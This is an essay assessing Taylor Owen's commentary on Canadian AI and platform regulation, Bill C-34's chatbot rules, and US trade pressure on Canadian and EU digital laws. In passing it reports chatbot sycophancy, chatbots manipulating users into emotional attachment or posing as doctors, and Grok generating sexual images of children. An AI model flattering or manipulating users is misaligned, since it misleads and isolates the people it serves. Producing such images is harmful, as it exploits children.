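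One objection is that "possible" could mean one chance in ten or one in a billion, and sensible policy depends on which. Another is that caution could also lead to deaths by delaying useful medical AI. If the danger is decades away, rules written now may not suit the technology that exists by then. Bengio may also overstate how much he and LeCun agree, because LeCun has publicly dismissed warnings of human extinction in much harsher terms.

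These objections limit how much caution is reasonable, but they do not rule out all caution. Testing a powerful model before release is a fairly small burden, so even a small chance of disaster could justify it. Stopping AI development altogether would need much better evidence.

Owen's two positions are compatible, because a government can start with deepfakes and still take Bengio seriously, and because Owen's endorsement of Bengio is narrower than it first sounds. He said "we need to heed" straight after describing Bengio's worry about commercial incentives, which was that executives may play down the risks and that even university labs mostly work on making AI more powerful instead of safer. This closely resembles Owen's 2019 argument about platforms. He was sympathetic to the precautionary argument, but he did not say that governments should deal with extinction first.

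In the OpenAI video, Owen wanted countries to "iterate, experiment" and learn from each other, which takes time. This approach works for deepfakes, because a country can fix a bad rule after seeing it fail, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Canada had already failed twice to pass an online harms law, so a government that took the problems in order might reach existential risk very late. The subject became more urgent in September 2026, when the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for action on the risks (Karadeglija, 2026, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*).

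### What Owen recommended to the government

Canada had already tried to pass the kind of large AI scheme Owen was wary of. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 from 2022, would have set general rules for "high-impact" AI systems, but it lapsed along with the Online Harms Act in January 2025.

In September 2025, the new government appointed Owen to its AI Strategy Task Force, where McGill University said he would work on safe AI and public confidence. The following January, he submitted *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, written with Helen Hayes, a colleague at his McGill centre. Owen (2026) argued that Canada did not need a general AI law, at least at first, and could instead amend and reintroduce two earlier bills: the Online Harms Act, this time covering AI, and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, the privacy part of C-27. He accepted that these might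 eventually fall short and that Canada might then need a separate AI law.

Owen called the two bills "existing" governance frameworks, but neither had become law. In 2023, "existing laws first" sounded like advice to enforce current laws, which a government can do quickly. By 2026, it meant passing two large bills that had already died once. This was no longer obviously a shortcut, though it still had some merit because the drafts were ready and other countries had similar laws to learn from.

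The report also makes his 2023 lessons more concrete. A Digital Safety Commission could demand companies' data, audit their algorithms and penalise them. Companies would have to assess and reduce serious risks before and after releasing an AI system. People could ask for a human to review important automated decisions, and standing citizens' assemblies could give the public a say in AI policy. His three priorities are citizen safety, reliable information and democratic legitimacy. Existential risk is not among them, but the duty to assess risks before release could still cover it. For that duty, he cites the European Union's rules on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

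Other Task Force members had different ideas, and BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* (2026) described the result as "fractured". Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian company Cohere, wanted to begin with a shared list of risks that people can see and measure. The Logic reported that some members preferred voluntary measures and incentives. *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations* (Osman, 2026) reported that several members did want AI safety rules in the online harms and privacy bills, but the government was already expected to introduce both bills. It is therefore hard to say how much difference Owen made.

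### Tumbler Ridge and Bill C-34

In February 2026, less than a month after Owen submitted his report, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police. The case fits Owen's argument against self-regulation, since a private company had decided alone what was dangerous enough to report. It also exposed a gap in his recommendations, which did not cover when a company should go to the police, although he had asked for crisis-response protocols for chatbots.

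In June, the government published a national AI strategy and introduced an online safety bill and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). This was broadly the approach Owen had proposed. The online safety bill, C-34, is called the Safe Social Media Act but also covers chatbots.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as one that the public can use online, that converses in a human-like way and whose answers its developer has not fully scripted. The service must also be able to simulate a lasting relationship, such as friendship or therapy. The rules would apply to chatbots with more users than a threshold that the cabinet will set, and to smaller ones that it considers a significant risk. They would almost certainly cover ChatGPT. A customer in Moffatt's position would still have to rely on the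 law of negligence, because the rules would not cover a scripted airline chatbot.

The bill adopts a good deal of what Owen asked for:

| Owen's recommendation | Bill C-34 |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the online harms law to AI | Yes, for chatbots. Companies must reduce the risk that a chatbot gives users any of the seven kinds of harmful content from the 2024 bill |
| Crisis protocols | Yes. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff |
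| A Digital Safety Commission | Yes, with powers to inspect companies, issue orders and impose penalties |
| Visible labels on AI content | Partly. Social media services must label realistic synthetic content, but only if it meets criteria that regulations will set |
| Fraud and scams as a category of harm | No |
| A separate ombudsperson for complaints | No. The Commission would support users itself |

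The bill also has rules against chatbots posing as humans, doctors or lawyers, or manipulating users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people. The labelling rule is much closer to what Owen wrongly thought the 2024 bill contained. Leaving out fraud is harder to defend after the fake investment ads during the 2025 election.

The bill is cautious on the question that Tumbler Ridge raised. It would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. Companies would at least have a public standard, but section 17 does not itself require them to follow it.

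The new bill does not cover stand-alone image generators, which the 2024 bill probably missed too, because an app that only makes images for its user is neither a chatbot nor social media under the bill. The cabinet could add such apps later if they pose a significant risk to children, but their makers would then only have to protect children and be transparent. The bill also lacks the general rules that a broad AI law might set for AI that screens job applicants or triages patients.

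Some AI safety advocates want more too. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Ridder (2026) reported that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, thought the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, said Ottawa would have to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users.

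The bill is not yet law. In early December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Cost, innovation and privacy

Businesses do not yet know what complying with the bill would cost. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, a law firm's note to its clients, warns that future regulations will define key parts of the system. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 important decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and a commission that does not exist yet. Owen's report replies in general terms that Canada needs to build its ability to regulate AI and improve the rules over time. Flexibility is useful when the technology changes this fast, but it does not explain why Parliament should put off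 so many basic choices, including how many users a chatbot needs before the rules apply.

Owen responds to the worry that regulation will slow innovation by arguing that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. He cites surveys in which only 46% of Canadians said they trust AI systems and 88% supported stronger governance. The surveys show that rules would be popular, but not that they would increase adoption. According to Owen's own report, Canadians are taking up AI at "a historically unprecedented rate" despite their distrust. He argues more convincingly that companies that profit from AI should be legally responsible for its risks, even if this slows them down a little.

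The loudest privacy objection is to the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. To enforce it, platforms would have to check everyone's age. MediaPolicy.ca expects most adults to pass based on their search and posting history, but people close to 16 would have to show photo ID or have their faces scanned. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked MPs to rethink the age checks and make the Commission more independent. Owen's January report recommended safer design and high-privacy settings by default, but not a ban. The bill moves some way towards this approach by letting the Commission exempt platforms that protect children adequately, though MediaPolicy.ca points out that the ban could take effect before the Commission is ready to grant exemptions.

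Chatbots raise a separate privacy problem. The bill exempts private messages on social media but not conversations with chatbots. To interrupt a user who mentions suicide or murder, the company's software has to scan what people write, often in confidence, for signs of either. Better privacy settings can limit who sees the results and how long the company keeps them, but the software would still have to scan the conversations.

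Free expression came up again when Owen testified to the committee. Conservative MPs wanted a narrower definition of hatred, and other critics shared Docquir's worry about the removal of lawful posts. Owen asked the Conservatives, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?", referring to Canada's constitutional bill of rights. This is a good reply for social media feeds, because a platform can stop promoting a post without deleting it. It does not work for chatbots, which have no feed to adjust. A company has to change what the chatbot will say to reduce the risk of a harmful answer. The bill keeps the 2024 safeguard for expression on social media, but its section on harmful chatbot answers has no similar safeguard.

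## US technology power and other countries' freedom to regulate

Most of the companies that Canada wants to regulate are American, so its freedom to pass laws like Bill C-34 depends partly on the US government. Owen took up this problem in November 2024, soon after Donald Trump won a second term as president. In *How will Trump 2.0 impact AI?*, Owen said that he had just spent a week in the UK and Europe, where people who work on technology and democracy had told him of "five broad worries":

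- Technology money would join with political power, until the US government and a few companies had the same interests.
- Other democracies would lose digital sovereignty, which is a country's practical ability to set and enforce its own rules for technology.
- American researchers and civil society groups that study online misinformation would fall silent under political attack, in the name of free speech.
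- Countries might start to talk seriously about building their own communications infrastructure. (This is more of an opening than a worry.)
- AI would probably go largely unregulated.

Owen did not name the people he had spoken to, so it is hard to tell which details came from them. But he soon moved from reporting these worries to making his own confident predictions about what Canada and Europe would do. He was more tentative about infrastructure, mostly asking questions, and he called the future of AI policy "a bit of a mystery".

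| Owen's forecast | Result so far |
| --- | --- |
| The US government and a few technology companies come to share the same interests | Partly borne out |
| Canada gives up its digital services tax | Borne out |
| Canada gives up its streaming law | Partly borne out |
| Canada gives up its news payment law | Not borne out yet |
| Countries develop few new digital policies | Wrong |
| The EU does not enforce its Digital Services Act against X | Wrong |
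| US universities abandon misinformation researchers | Partly borne out |
| Trump ends Section 230 (raised only as a question) | Did not happen in his first year |
| Countries talk more about national infrastructure | Borne out, at least in Canada |
| The US leaves AI largely unregulated | Mostly borne out in 2025 |

### How trade pressure works

Owen thought that trade agreements would be Trump's main lever. He expected the United States to reopen its free trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and the Canadian government, "whoever is in power", to fold. He gave only the outline, but the steps are roughly these:

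1. Canada passes a law that mostly costs American companies money.
2. The companies complain to the US government, which treats the law as a trade barrier.
3. The US government threatens new tariffs, or refuses to discuss lowering the old ones.
4. Canadian exporters who have nothing to do with the internet stand to lose much more than the law brings in.
5. Canada drops the law, and other governments think twice before passing one like it.

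The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. When trade talks failed on 21 August 2026, the United States was about to put a 50% tariff on roughly $28 billion of Canadian goods, according to *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on Canada-U.S. trade negotiations* (Carney, 2026). If the same goods kept crossing the border, the duties would come to about $14 billion. Google pays Canadian news organisations $100 million a year under the news law. A government could sincerely believe in that law and still decide that keeping it was not worth a trade war.

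### What happened to the three Canadian laws

The first measure Canada dropped was its digital services tax, a 3% levy on what the largest technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, earned from Canadian users. Trump cut off trade talks over the tax in June 2025. On 29 June, the day before it was first due to be collected, Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) announced that Canada would rescind the tax and that the two countries would aim for a deal by 21 July. Parliament repealed the tax in March 2026, and Department of Justice Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) backdates the repeal to 20 June 2024, the day the tax became law.

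Owen was right about this, and the concession achieved little, since the talks continued for more than a year afterward and then collapsed. But his 2019 table listed "fair taxation" among the policies with the lowest regulatory risk. That may have been true at home, where taxing large foreign companies is popular, but the table left out how other governments would react.

The Online Streaming Act is a more complicated case. It lets Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, make services such as Netflix support Canadian programmes. In May 2026, the CRTC said large services would have to contribute 15% of their Canadian revenue, three times the earlier rate. Hollywood's trade association and the US ambassador both objected. The Associated Press's *Canadian government tells regulator to back off on charging streamers* (2026) reports that in early June the government told the CRTC to back down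 and promised $600 million of public money instead. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the decision was about affordability. His culture minister, Marc Miller, said American objections were not the only reason, which suggests they were part of it.

But Canada then refused to go further. The Act also allows "discoverability" rules, which would make services promote Canadian and French-language content. The United States wanted these rules changed, and Carney later cited that demand as one reason for ending the talks. AFP's *How the French language contributed to the US-Canada trade war* (2026) quotes him calling such demands "threats" to the French language. Days after the talks collapsed, The Canadian Press' *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (2026) reported that the regulator would continue its work on Canadian content.

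Geist (2026) suggests in *Culture Off the Table?* that Canada's government was willing to cut payments for culture and news but not to give up its power over how services distribute and promote culture. Owen's forecast missed this distinction. It also left out domestic politics, where a prime minister who traded away protection for French would lose support in Quebec. The power Canada kept is closer to Owen's own concerns, because discoverability rules, which are not yet in place, would govern what a service's software promotes.

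Canada has not reinstated the payments. In September, an opposition leader asked Carney whether he would reconsider, since the concessions had failed, and he answered "No", according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says he won’t backtrack* (2026). By November the government's position was less clear. The Canadian Press' *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026) reports that the budget provided the $600 million for one year only, and that a government spokesperson said the CRTC could still impose some contribution later.

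Canada's news payment law, the Online News Act, is still in force. Owen called it the "News Media Bargaining Code", which is the name of Australia's version. Meta has avoided paying by blocking news since 2023, and now hopes that a trade deal will settle the matter. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quotes Rachel Curran, Meta's Canadian policy director, as saying this was "very likely", and calls her remark a pressure tactic.

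Politico then reported that the government had almost agreed to exempt Meta before the talks collapsed. howardalaw (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, notes that the story relies on one anonymous official. Under the rumoured terms, Meta would bring news back and pay publishers nothing under the Act, although it might pay some of them to use their articles in its AI products. The head of a publishers' association thought it was only a rumour. Unifor, a large Canadian union, took it seriously enough to ask Miller to reject any such deal in its letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026). If the exemption goes through, Owen will have been right in substance, even if the law is not repealed.

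### New laws and a European fine

Owen also forecast more broadly that trade pressure would discourage countries from making new digital policies while Trump was in office. Canada is a good counterexample. Karadeglija describes two weeks in June 2026 when the government gave way on the streaming payments, moving to block them, but also introduced its online safety and privacy bills. In Europe, a ban on AI tools that "undress" people in photographs took effect in early December.

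Some governments also lost interest in regulating AI for their own reasons. According to McGill University, Owen wrote after a February 2025 summit in Paris that they were turning from AI's risks to attracting foreign investment. A country that drops a law to attract data centres has not lost its sovereignty, because it made that choice itself.

Owen also said that Europe was "very unlikely" to enforce its Digital Services Act against X. In late 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that regulators objected that X's blue checkmarks were a deceptive design that could expose users to scams. AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that in July the EU accepted X's proposals to fix its violations.

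The forecast was wrong, but it was based on real pressure. X asked an EU court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the company. A harder case, over Grok, is still to come. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) says that Grok made at least 23,000 sexual images of children, and asks what regulators can hope to achieve on more disputed content if they cannot enforce the law over these images.

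Europe may have held out when Canada gave up its tax partly because the EU is a much larger market, which fits Owen's 2019 argument that countries regulating together are harder to ignore. The laws were also different, since Canada's tax took money from American companies every year while Europe's rules mostly govern their conduct. Canada kept its safety bill when it dropped the tax, which suggests that the kind of law matters. But that bill has not passed, and the United States could still object to it.

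### Are these laws protectionist?

The American complaint that laws like Canada's single out American companies has some merit. The tax applied only to very large firms, most of them American, and the streaming payments would have supported Canadian productions. The US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, said American firms wanted to invest in Canada under a "fair, nonburdensome framework".

Supporters reply that foreign companies were getting an advantage. Unifor says that Canadian broadcasters must already spend up to 25% of their revenue on Canadian and Indigenous content. The finance department argued that without the tax, many large technology companies might pay nothing on what they earn from Canadians. It had always preferred an international agreement, and Canada acted alone while waiting for one. Requiring foreign companies to meet obligations that local ones already meet is not protectionism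 in the usual sense.

This reply works less well for the news law, which in practice applied to two American companies and directed money to Canadian publishers. Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that both the streaming and the news laws failed in foreseeable ways and that taxpayers are now covering the cost. Some publishers told an auditor that they had earned more before news disappeared from social media. One can object to American pressure and accept Canada's right to pass the news law, yet still think that it was a bad law and that digital sovereignty is not a reason to keep it.

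The Trump administration has also called European platform rules censorship. The Commission responded to the court challenge by saying that the EU has a "sovereign right" to protect its citizens. But the EU can have the right to write a law that still restricts speech. A better answer in X's case is that a rule against misleading checkmarks does not stop anyone from expressing an opinion. The censorship objection applies more to discoverability rules, because a service that has to promote some songs will promote others less, though it doesn't have to remove any.

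### Inside the United States

Owen expected Musk's companies, defence contractors such as Palantir and cryptocurrency investors to do well under Trump. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Justice Department's support for X was its second intervention for a Musk company in three months. The first, in July 2026, was in a lawsuit that accuses xAI of illegally running dozens of gas turbines to power a data centre.

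But Musk and Trump did not always want the same things. Musk led the administration's cost-cutting office for about four months, until May 2025. He then called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination", and the two fell out publicly, though relations later improved. Owen had also expected Musk to see AI as a cheap replacement for government workers. Musk's office cut many jobs, but federal spending rose that year rather than falling by the third that Owen had mentioned.

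Misinformation research has been damaged, but less than Owen predicted. He said that universities would probably abandon these researchers "entirely" and that their work would become impossible. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the best-known groups, had lost most of its staff by mid-2024, before the video. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, began cancelling misinformation research grants, citing free speech as a reason. That December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. But the University of Washington kept its misinformation centre open in 2025, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate produced the estimate of Grok's images that Vergnolle cites.

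Owen also worried that Trump might end Section 230, which could make it harder for platforms to moderate abuse. This is slightly at odds with his Taylor Swift video, in which he had suggested removing some of platforms' liability protection. The two views are compatible if he wants to narrow the protection only for amplified posts. Section 230 survived Trump's first year back in office.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was an exception, but Owen was mostly right about the administration's first year.

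### Depending on a few suppliers

Owen had made two earlier videos about relying on a handful of companies. Days before Taiwan's January 2024 election, Owen (2024) pointed out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, 110 miles from mainland China. China needs the chips too, which might deter it from attacking. If China did attack, Taiwan might destroy the factories itself, and Owen thought AI would lose years of progress. He wanted more countries to make chips, though he admitted this would be difficult and expensive.

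The other video, *How AI models are grabbing the world's data* (Owen, 2024), described AI companies' gathering of training data as a "historic land grab". Owen argued that Meta and Google had an advantage because their users had already given them so much data. As evidence that regulation helps, he noted that Meta had paused plans to train AI on Europeans' data after Ireland's privacy regulator objected. Meta went ahead less than a year later, in May 2025, after making changes the regulator had asked for, so the law gave Europeans better terms but did not keep their data out of Meta's models.

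By the time of the Trump video, Owen was asking whether Canada should leave its media infrastructure to Musk, who owned a major social network and dominated satellite broadband. In April 2025, Owen and Helen Hayes called Canada's failure to regulate its digital space a national security concern. According to McGill's summary, Canadians at the time saw the United States as a greater foreign threat than China or Russia.

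In June 2025, McGill announced that Owen was one of the advisers helping to build Gander, a Canadian social network that lets people tailor their own feeds. Gander applies his argument directly. If the trouble with platforms is their design, and the United States can punish countries that try to change that design by law, one option is to build a different platform. This is much cheaper than building a chip factory, but it is hard to get people to join a network when their friends are all on Instagram.

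Owen should also disclose Gander as an interest when he writes about digital sovereignty, because a Canadian network stands to gain if Canadians turn away from American ones or if the Canadian government supports local alternatives. Three months after the announcement, Owen was advising that government on AI. Gander came after the Trump video, so it does not explain his forecasts.
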